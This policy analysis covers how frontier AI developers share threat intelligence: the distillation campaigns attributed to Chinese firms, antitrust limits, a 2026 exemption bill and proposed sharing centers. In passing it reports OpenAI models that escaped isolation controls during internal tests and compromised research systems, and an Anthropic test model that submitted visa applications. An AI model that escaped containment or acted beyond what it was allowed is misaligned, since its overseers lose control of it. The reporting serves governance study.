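On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). This widened the list beyond the three companies Anthropic had named in February. It also gave developers outside the FMF a public warning, although a list of companies is of limited help when those companies buy access through resellers under false names.

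Chinese state media had already responded to Bloomberg's April report by calling the cooperation evidence of US "anxiety over China's rapid progress", as quoted in Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). Chinese officials had also reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks with the United States, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

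The officials are right that distillation is common, and the FMF's own brief describes it as a valuable technique. The dispute is about permission and deception. A company that distils its own model, or one whose license allows it, doesn't need thousands of false accounts. A stronger reply from China's defenders is that US developers trained their own models on internet material, often without asking its authors. Just Security treats this charge of hypocrisy as an obvious counterargument that any serious discussion has to address.

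People also disagree about how much distillation helps the copier. Meserole testified that US models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. IAPS is more cautious, noting that training on another model's answers doesn't always improve a model. Outsiders can count accounts and exchanges, but they would need to see a Chinese company's training process to measure what it gained.

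### Why companies share more readily when they are the victims

Distillation harms the developer directly, because the copier may sell a similar model for less or give it away, whereas most of the harm from fraud falls on outsiders. This difference affects how much members value a warning. In the earlier example of six members, each report left its sender worse off by 3 and every other member better off by 1. If recipients valued reports half as much because the victims were outsiders, each member would gain 2.5 from the other five members' reports but lose 3 by sending its own, and sharing would collapse however patient the members were.

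Developers also have more reason to help a rival stop distillation than to help it stop the invoice group. If Developer A bans the invoice group and the group moves to Developer B, Developer A no longer has the problem. But Developer A may suffer if Developer B fails to stop distillation. A Chinese company that can't copy Claude may be able to copy a comparable OpenAI model, and the resulting cheap product would still compete with Claude, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to help OpenAI prevent copying. This resembles Hausken's finding that firms share more when an attack on one can spread to another.

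Reporting distillation is probably also less embarrassing than reporting fraud, because the company is describing a theft by a foreign competitor, which implies that its model is worth stealing. Anthropic's report is still unflattering, since 24,000 fraudulent accounts got through its checks, but distillation is easier than fraud to discuss with rivals and politicians.

The FMF agreement is some evidence for this explanation. Its members defined threats as things people do to models, and put harm to the rest of society mostly under "capabilities of concern", where the examples are catastrophic. Ordinary fraud against the public fits neither category well. Developers do sometimes share information when outsiders bear the harm, as OpenAI did when it warned about the Kenyan posts, but that case involved one account and a marketing scheme.

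The companies' own losses may not fully explain why they cooperated against distillation. The accused were Chinese, Congress and the White House were already concerned, and the FMF could present the problem as one of national security. A distillation campaign of the same size by a US startup would better test whether losses are enough to make the developers cooperate, because it would harm them in much the same way but earn them less political credit for working together.

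Some of the six members also had less at stake than others. Bloomberg's story named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer that releases a model under a license permitting distillation has less reason to worry about someone copying it. This may explain why the story did not name Meta, which has released its Llama models for download, though Meta may have taken part without being named.

### Developers outside the agreement

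The agreement leaves out many companies whose services attackers use. Its members don't include xAI (which Just Security calls SpaceXAI), any startups or smaller developers, or any Chinese developers. Cloud platforms and resellers that offer several companies' models are mostly outside it too, except those that members run. IAPS points out that many smaller providers lack the expertise to defend against distillation, which creates a risk for the rest of the industry.

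xAI would be the most straightforward addition. It competes for the same customers as the existing members and can see how people use its chatbot, so it could both recognise a banned group and report new ones. Whether it has applied to join, or would meet the FMF's safety criteria, is not public.

Developers of open models have less information about users to share, because they can't monitor downloaded copies. They could still report jailbreaks and other flaws, and benefit from learning about them, although they can't fix copies already downloaded. Companies that release open models can join the Forum, as Meta has.

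Including Chinese developers would be much harder. FMF members could hardly discuss how to catch DeepSeek if DeepSeek took part. On other subjects, excluding Chinese developers is a drawback, since attackers also use Chinese models such as Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba might be willing to exchange information about ordinary criminals, but it could not be expected to report on its own government, and US developers would have the same difficulty reporting on theirs.

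In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it intended to test voluntary sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier AI companies. In May, it was still "working to expand" the arrangement to such companies and exploring how to share with governments. Its list of publications in September included no announcement that the test had begun. The forum may have started it without an announcement, but it has not named any non-member taking part.

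A pilot would force the FMF to settle questions that the six founding signatories could leave vague. A newcomer would have to accept the nine permitted uses without having paid for the FMF's work or passed its safety criteria, and existing members would have to decide how much to share with it. They might start by sharing jailbreaks and withholding details of threat actors. That would limit the damage from a leak, but the newcomer would still not recognise the invoice group when the group signed up for its service.

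## 2025 to 2026: Antitrust law and sharing among AI developers

The 2015 Act lets competitors exchange cyber threat information without breaking antitrust law, but Congress wrote it to address attacks on computer networks. In July 2026, four members of Congress proposed a separate exemption for AI security risks. Their bill would also let AI developers agree to delay their models, so it is now part of a larger debate about whether these companies should slow down together.

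### Why exchanging information can break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". As Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A company that acts alone doesn't violate Section 1, because a violation requires an agreement.

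Exchanging information isn't automatically illegal, but it can help companies reach an agreement to limit competition or serve as evidence of one. Two rivals that tell each other next month's prices can keep them high without promising to. Sharing a list of a criminal group's accounts carries much less risk, because Developer B learns nothing from it about Developer A's prices or plans.

The antitrust risk grows when developers move from sharing threat intelligence to agreeing whom to sell to or discussing their release plans. If both developers suspect that a reseller is supplying accounts to criminals and agree to stop selling to it, the reseller could sue them for organising a boycott. Or Developer A's investigator might reveal a release date to a competitor by mentioning that her team is too busy to help until a new model comes out in March.

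Antitrust mistakes can be expensive because private plaintiffs who win can usually recover three times their losses. AI developers have more reason for caution than the members of a large ISAC, because an agreement among six leading companies could affect most of the market.

### The agencies' statement of 2014 and the guidelines withdrawn in 2024

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, found that legal advice had made some companies hesitant to share threat information with competitors. In an April 2014 joint statement, quoted by Just Security, the agencies said that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that threat information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

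The statement appears to still be in effect. In their August 2026 Just Security article, Schnabel and Crane mention no withdrawal and recommend that the agencies issue a similar statement for AI. But the existing statement only describes how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law, so it can't stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing.

In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented.

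The withdrawal of the guidelines took away a document that a company's lawyers could cite when approving a project, though it didn't change the Sherman Act. The guidelines had explained how the agencies would analyse a collaboration and set out "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. One zone covered groups whose members together held no more than 20% of a market, so it probably wouldn't have covered the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The loss therefore matters more for small developers. It also matters more for joint research than for threat intelligence, because the 2014 statement addresses threat intelligence directly.

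The agencies have asked for public comments on replacing the guidelines, and several research groups urged the agencies to cover AI security. In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. As of August, the agencies had issued no guidance on AI.

Companies can ask either agency to review a particular plan, but Schnabel and Crane point out that this often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge registered joint research projects under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses. These protections could suit a long-term project to test models, but not a warning that has to go out the same day.

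### What the 2015 Act covers

The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption requires a cybersecurity threat. The U.S. Code defines this, roughly, as an action through a computer system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. Four examples show how well this definition fits what AI developers might share.

The Act covers an attacker's internet address if a malicious program receives its instructions from there, whether the company sharing the address is a bank or an AI developer. The invoice group's addresses are harder to classify. The group asked for help with a program that steals passwords, so addresses tied to that program should qualify, but those tied only to fake invoices might not, because fraud can succeed without harming anyone's computer system.

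A jailbreak could count as a "method of defeating a security control", which the Act includes among its indicators. It is unclear whether a model's training to refuse harmful requests is a security control in the Act's sense, meaning something that protects a system or its information. A jailbreak that makes a model reveal another customer's files clearly defeats such a control. One that makes the model give instructions for making a poison leaves the developer's system working normally and its data intact, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on the Act.

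It is also uncertain whether the Act covers distillation queries. Someone copying a model asks questions and receives answers, as any customer does, and the Act excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms. But many copiers use business accounts, which have commercial terms, and they also lie about who they are and return after bans. A developer could also argue that extracting a model's hidden reasoning harms the confidentiality of the developer's information. This argument seems reasonable, but the first company to test it in court would be taking a risk.

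The Act probably doesn't cover a finding that a model has a dangerous capability. If Google discovers that its model gives useful help with a biological weapon, no attack has occurred, and the model may be working as designed. The Act would cover a software flaw that a model discovers, but probably not the general finding that the model is good at discovering flaws.

Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that the Act already covers relevant research shared between AI developers, but recommends an explicit exemption. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary of the new bill by Senator Adam Schiff's office, goes further and states that no equivalent protection exists for sharing information about AI threats. That claim is too strong, because some AI threats are also ordinary cyber threats.

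### The 2026 bill

Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate on July 23, 2026, as S. 5105. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, lead the House version, H.R. 9914. The Senate text of the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six risks that companies could work on together. In the table, "hostile state" means China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and the examples don't come from the bill.

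| Covered risk | A possible example |
|---|---|
| A hostile state or its companies steal, distil, weaponise or develop AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese company copies a model with advanced hacking abilities |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | Tests show that a model gives expert help with a dangerous virus |
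| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | An AI agent disables a power company's controls |
| AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor or control it | A model evades the software that watches it |
| AI improves AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | A model speeds up the development of cyber weapons |
| Unauthorised access to AI creates one of these risks or benefits a hostile state | A criminal uses stolen keys to reach a powerful unreleased model |

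The bill's definition of unauthorised access includes systematic querying designed to copy a model's abilities, which settles much of the doubt about distillation. But a US startup that distilled Claude would fall under the bill only if the copying created a substantial risk of a harm such as a weapon or a loss of control, so developers would have clear protection for discussing DeepSeek but much less for discussing a domestic competitor.

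The bill is broader than the 2015 Act for dangerous capabilities and narrower for everyday crime:

| Information | 2015 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| An address that controls a malicious program | Yes | Only if linked to a covered risk |
| A jailbreak | Arguable | Yes, if it unlocks something like help with weapons |
| A pattern of distillation queries | Arguable | Yes, if a hostile state benefits or a covered risk follows |
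| A finding about a dangerous capability | Probably not | Yes, for the listed dangers |
| The invoice group's accounts | Only details tied to the password-stealing program | Probably not |

The invoice group therefore falls mostly outside the bill, and probably outside the FMF agreement too, so neither would do much to help the people who receive the fake invoices.

### Limits on using the exemption

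A company receiving information would be protected only if it used the information for AI security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. This would give some legal force to the promise FMF members make to each other. A developer that trained its next model on a rival's biology questions would lose the exemption, though the rival would first have to discover the misuse.

The sharing provision also doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. Google could tell OpenAI which reseller's accounts were copying Gemini, and each company could separately decide to ban those accounts. A joint decision to refuse the reseller's business might be a boycott. The companies could try to defend it under the bill's other provision, on limiting the use of AI, but they would first have to notify the Justice Department.

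If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had probably acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they account for an insubstantial part of what the companies did. This test could be hard to meet for distillation, the problem the bill's sponsors emphasise most. Developers want to prevent distillation partly because cheap copies take their customers, and a plaintiff would surely bring that up. A court might accept that protecting national security and protecting sales required the same action, but the company would already be defending a lawsuit by then. The 2015 Act protects companies better on this point because it requires courts to promptly dismiss suits over proper sharing.

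Even if a company met this burden, the attorney general could ask a judge to stop the cooperation by showing that it was likely to increase AI security risks overall, for instance because the companies were sharing dangerous jailbreaks too widely.

The bill does not require developers to share threat intelligence, so they could free-ride as easily as they can now. It also gives no protection against privacy or defamation claims.

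### Agreements to delay models

The bill's other exemption would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They wouldn't need its approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for a delay. The department would have to keep the notices from the public, so customers might never learn why a model was delayed.

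Agreeing to hold back a product is a much bigger step than sharing threat intelligence because it restricts output, a classic Section 1 violation. The explicit ban on price-fixing and boycotts applies only to the sharing provision, which the summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office doesn't mention. A price-fixing deal disguised as a safety delay would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but the drafters could easily have applied the ban to both provisions.

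Schnabel and Crane argue that companies need to coordinate delays because of distillation. A developer can slow this copying by offering a new model only to trusted partners at first, but this achieves little if a rival sells a comparable model to the general public, because the copier can use that instead. They also suggest that several companies might want to give the government more than 30 days to examine a model before release, but that none would want to be the only one waiting.

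### The bill's status

The American Institute of Physics' tracking page for the Senate bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists only the bill's introduction, and neither chamber appears to have passed it. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Senators may also have tried a faster route through the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption didn't survive the negotiations.

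Schiff's office lists Google, several technology associations and Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing center, among the bill's supporters. Google is the only FMF member on the list, but the list is incomplete.

### The dispute over an exemption

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow development together. He asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin work.

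Three days later, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the administration took a similar view. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

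These critics were responding to a coordinated slowdown, and their objection is much weaker against the exchange of indicators. Google telling OpenAI about a hacker doesn't make it harder for a startup to enter the market. A startup could be at a disadvantage if only the large companies receive the warnings, but that is a reason to admit more companies, and the bill's exemption isn't limited to FMF members. Ferguson's 2024 dissent also suggests that he doesn't object to guidance on how competitors may work together. By combining sharing with delay, the sponsors have exposed the fairly modest proposal for sharing to objections against the far more ambitious proposal for delay.

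Private plaintiffs moved quickly too. On September 18, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI), according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They claim that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, mostly by publishing an essay and supportive replies on the same day. The suit isn't about threat intelligence and may fail, but it was filed within six days. This supports Schnabel and Crane's point that friendly statements from federal agencies don't protect a company from suits by anyone else.

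For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked a panel of antitrust experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI. Most opposed an exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance or answer companies' questions promptly. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify rules that restrict competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe work. The court rejected that defence, so good intentions may not make an agreement that suppresses competition legal.

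The panel was considering slowdowns, which are legally harder than sharing, so its members would presumably see even less need for an antitrust exemption for threat intelligence. Evan Miller of the law firm V&E also writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Schnabel and Crane partly agree, writing in Just Security that existing law presumably allows some sharing of AI security information and that the 2015 Act may not have changed much about what was legal. But they argue that certainty is valuable in itself. A researcher who finds a flaw affecting three companies' models needs an answer from the legal department the same day, and the department can't give one if every exchange requires its own analysis.

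### Whether fear of antitrust law has stopped an exchange

The best evidence that antitrust law discouraged sharing is Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns kept members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) from discussing how to counter distillation. He was in a position to know, and rivalry doesn't explain very well why they avoided the subject, since each developer benefits when the others prevent their models from being copied.

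But Meserole represents companies that would benefit from an exemption. A plan to counter distillation could also involve agreeing which resellers to refuse or who gets access to new models, and antitrust law is meant to make companies hesitate over such agreements. His testimony is therefore stronger evidence that the law has discouraged joint action than that it has stopped companies from warning each other.

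The other evidence is less direct. Schnabel and Crane report that, in off-the-record discussions, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as an obstacle to cooperation. They also quote a 2024 analysis in which the Institute for Law & AI predicted that "risk-averse" legal teams would be unlikely to allow much cooperation without guidance. Felstead notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market, and suggests that fear of regulators may be why. Wanting to keep trade secrets from a competitor would explain that just as well.

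Companies have still shared a good deal of threat intelligence, both through the FMF and directly with each other. Reports of this sharing don't mention any lawyer refusing to release a list of accounts or addresses, or any lawsuit over threat intelligence. Legal caution may instead have caused delays, such as the year it took to settle the FMF agreement, and lawyers may still slow down individual exchanges.

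The government's automated system lost half its participants in 2021 despite the 2015 Act, which is another reason to doubt that an exemption alone would change much.

A company that would prefer not to contribute can also use antitrust law as an excuse. The other members can't see its legal advice, so they can't easily tell whether it is being cautious or free-riding. An exemption would remove that excuse, though the company could still cite privacy law or its contracts with customers. The FMF could provide better evidence by publishing how many proposed exchanges its members' lawyers had blocked or delayed, and whether those exchanges involved indicators, dangerous capabilities or joint action against a customer.

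## 2025 to 2026: Plans for a sharing center for AI

In July 2025, the US government proposed an ISAC for AI, the AI-ISAC. By early December 2026, it had not opened the center. The White House has instead launched a clearinghouse for software flaws and a task force that wants AI developers to report incidents, and an industry group has proposed its own exchange. These bodies would handle different kinds of information, and it is unclear which, if any, Developer A would tell about the invoice group.

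### The AI-ISAC proposal

In January 2025, CISA released a playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a program in which the agency plans cyber defense with companies and foreign partners. According to CISA, the playbook guides partners on sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems. It also describes how that information is protected and what the agency will do with it. Following the playbook is voluntary. A developer whose model was attacked would know whom to contact, but the playbook didn't create a membership body or a regular exchange between companies.

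The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 23, 2025, called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the work of creating it to the Department of Homeland Security, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Homeland Security would lead, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry.

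The plan was vague about membership. It called for sharing information about AI security threats "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors", which suggests members such as banks, hospitals and power companies. Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to help AI companies exchange information and brief the government, which could then alert other businesses. These two centers would share quite different information, because banks and hospitals can mostly describe attacks that reached them, while AI developers can describe the accounts behind the attacks.

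A private body at Kennedy Space Center in Florida also calls itself the AI-ISAC. It is separate from the center proposed in the Action Plan, so its existence doesn't mean that the government has carried out the proposal.

On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that the proposal was a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and no timeline. Officials and companies were still discussing how to balance government and industry leadership. Andersen didn't want to duplicate what companies already had, and hoped to design the center well enough that the industry wouldn't later feel it needed "a separate, parallel group". By then, members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) had been sharing information under their own agreement for ten months. Officials do not appear to have given a public update on the AI-ISAC since Andersen's remarks.

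### The June order and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The next presidential action on the subject was *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. It directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days and didn't mention the AI-ISAC. The Treasury was to consult CISA, the National Security Agency and the national cyber director. Companies would take part voluntarily.

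The clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, which advanced AI models can now find in large numbers. If an AI developer's model found a flaw in a program that hospitals use for scheduling, the clearinghouse would check that the flaw is real and that nobody else is already working on it, decide how urgent it is, and help get a fix to the hospitals. Without this coordination, several companies might scan the same program and overwhelm its maker with duplicate reports.

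The White House announced the result, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters story, describes it as a group of leading AI developers and providers of essential services that includes developers of open-source models. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, did not name the developers.

When Gold Eagle launched, the administration hadn't specified which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data, or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. A month later, experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026)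 said the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the program could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first.

Gold Eagle may find contributors more easily than an AI-ISAC would. A developer that reports a flaw in someone else's program isn't admitting that its own model helped criminals, and the hospital that receives the fix isn't a competitor. The developer may even gain publicity for its model's abilities. But Gold Eagle doesn't help Developer B recognise a banned customer, because it handles flaws in software, and a patch can't fix the problem of the invoice group's accounts.

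### The autumn task force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. It will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society, according to the announcement quoted in Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). It also plans to consult consumers and religious organisations, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

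Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders include Emil Michael, a senior defense official, and Andrew Ferguson, who had said three weeks earlier that people should be suspicious of AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption.

The task force first met on October 15 and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and biological risks and the control of AI models.

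Michael is building a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. The companies' main commitment is an accord that AI chief executives signed with Trump in September, which he has called "morally binding".

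The task force met again on November 12. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but did not adopt either proposal.

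CISA, whose parent department was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC, has been absent from the government's public discussions of the task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The agency already runs programs with many of these operators, while an intelligence director would have to build relationships with them or rely on those of another agency.

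The agency had already been losing influence. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cited sources who said CISA had a secondary role in the response to powerful hacking models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than a thousand staff, including AI security experts, had left by June. Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, insisted that the agency was ready for a leading role and noted that the June order named it throughout.

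In fifteen months, the government assigned the AI-ISAC to Homeland Security, the clearinghouse to the Treasury and the task force to the director of national intelligence. Each choice may have been sensible for its purpose, but an AI developer's investigator who finds a hacking group needs a single contact in government, and the three plans don't provide one.

### The case for using existing centers

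IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, responded to the Action Plan by arguing that the government doesn't need a new center for AI. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* points out that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that no one has set up a separate center for phishing or for malicious software. A bank has to defend against all of these at once, so it benefits from a center that covers them all and knows the banking industry. The government can already send intelligence about AI threats to the existing centers, which have procedures for handling sensitive material and exchange information with one another.

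This argument is convincing for the organisations under attack. A hospital that receives a fake invoice needs to know how to spot it, whether a person or a model wrote it. The argument is weaker for AI developers, whose most useful information concerns their own customers, because an analyst at the health industry's center can't close a customer's chatbot account. IT-ISAC, which has an interest in avoiding a competitor, says it has dedicated forums for AI threats. To make a new center unnecessary, it would have to attract the leading AI developers, and several of the largest technology companies stayed out of it in its earlier years.

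Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), also prefers existing channels. For developers, these include the FMF's agreement and the voluntary contacts many of them have with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His organisation runs one of these channels, so he has the same kind of interest as IT-ISAC. Even so, a new center would need to offer the six members something they can't already get by calling each other.

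Existing centers have relationships that a new one would take years to build. Denise Anderson, who leads the health industry's center, said at a 2026 conference that the attackers who flooded large US banks with traffic in 2012 also hit a small Midwestern bank by mistake, because it shared a name with one of their targets. Members of FS-ISAC sent staff to help the small bank restart its operations, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). A newly appointed AI-ISAC could quickly copy FS-ISAC's rules, but its members would not yet have the habit of sending staff to help a company they don't know.

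### A fusion center with access to government intelligence

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a government-backed "AI threat fusion center". A fusion center is usually a place where analysts from different organisations combine what they know. Hersman is concerned that developers and the government each have only part of the information. A developer may see someone ask detailed questions about a virus, while intelligence agencies may know which foreign programs are trying to make weapons from it, but that knowledge is classified.

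Hersman's main example is a dispute from June 2026. Anthropic had restricted who could use its Mythos 5 model because of the model's hacking abilities. On June 12, the government forced the company to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic disputed the decision, which it said was prompted by a narrow jailbreak. It restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman calls the episode a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went, without agreed facts.

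A fusion center might have let the two sides examine the jailbreak together before anyone withdrew a model. This might not have prevented the dispute, because they could have agreed on how the jailbreak worked and still disagreed about how much risk to accept.

Hersman expects the next crisis to involve biology, where she sees no established way for government and industry to share information. Her claim may be slightly too strong, since developers have contacts with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but voluntary contact with a testing body is not the same as regular access to intelligence about weapons programs. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Hersman cites a proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for a "federal fusion point" where information about AI risks would come together. A research group at Georgetown University, the Center for Security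 and Emerging Technology, has argued for giving developers national security intelligence.

The drawback is that developers would work closely with the agencies that can force them to withdraw their products. Banks had a similar worry about the FBI's role in the early sharing centers. Hersman acknowledges that trust is low after the June dispute and argues that this makes regular contact more necessary. She may be right, but the companies would probably want written limits on how officials could use what they learned.

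### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and finance, and gives each a lead agency. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Johnson (2026) reported in August that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, wants to add AI to the list and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. The proposed sector would include companies that develop and run AI systems, along with their data centers and chip suppliers. The nonprofit argues that many industries now depend on a handful of models, so one attack could affect several sectors.

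Designation would give AI companies access to federal services, often free, including help after an attack and real-time threat intelligence. It wouldn't create a sharing center, although most ISACs serve a recognised sector. Having a lead agency would make clear whom an AI company should call. The proposal, as reported, wouldn't require the companies to share intelligence in return.

The plan's definition of the sector is also very broad for this purpose. A chip factory and a chatbot company face different attackers, and the factory has no user accounts to report. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects advanced models to eventually count as critical infrastructure, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicts that agencies will fight over who would lead.

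### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On August 4, 2026, six months after Andersen spoke of avoiding a parallel group, the Open Secure AI Alliance published plans for one, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance is a group of more than 120 technology organisations associated with the chip company Nvidia. According to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would warn anyone affected. Members would then study what went wrong and publish guidance, which could include reusable tests and detection rules.

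The exchange focuses on AI systems that misbehave or fail, especially agents, which carry out tasks on their own. It might handle incidents like one from July. OpenAI said that during internal tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems and those of the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. No criminal was involved, so a conventional ISAC might not have treated it as an attack. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that such failures often have no patch and no recognisable signature, and that reports of near misses would be the most valuable because companies never publish them.

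SAFE is much more open than the FMF agreement. Its principles apply equally to open and proprietary AI systems, and no single vendor could control its findings. The organisers invited anyone to help write the guidelines. The principles Muncaster lists include no membership test, fee or duty to contribute, so a company that uses AI agents could presumably join as easily as one that develops them.

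In August, the exchange was still a request for proposals, and its organisers do not appear to have announced that it has started, so it has no record to judge. Its openness might discourage the most sensitive reports. A developer might tell five other developers with their own safety teams about a near miss, but hesitate to tell 120 organisations, some of which are its customers.

### Who would contribute, receive and pay

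Most of these designs are incomplete, so several entries in the table are inferences from what their supporters have published.

| Design | Who would contribute | Who would receive | Who would pay | What would discourage free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | AI developers, perhaps infrastructure operators | Both groups and the government | Undecided | Nothing announced |
| Existing ISACs | Their members and the government | Their members | Mostly members | Pressure from other members |
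| Fusion center | Developers and intelligence agencies | The same | Probably the government | Agencies could withhold intelligence |
| Critical infrastructure sector | Mostly the government | AI companies | Mostly the government | Nothing |
| SAFE | Organisations that develop or use AI | Members, and others through published guidance | Undecided | Nothing announced |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers and others that find flaws | Software makers and infrastructure operators | Probably the government | Less necessary, since many recipients have little to send |

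Fees are unlikely to keep the leading AI developers out of any of these bodies, since even FS-ISAC's top fee would be trivial for a company that spends billions on computers. Small AI companies and local hospitals might need free membership, but if the government pays for it, the center could face the same trouble MS-ISAC did when federal money ran out. The developers could afford to pay for everyone, and this would be more stable, but it would give them a strong claim to run the center.

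The fusion center has the most direct way to discourage free-riding, because intelligence agencies hold information that developers can't get elsewhere and could give fuller briefings to companies that share useful findings. The threat to withhold information isn't very credible in an emergency, however, because an agency that knew a hostile state was about to steal a model would be very unlikely to withhold a warning just because the developer had missed meetings.

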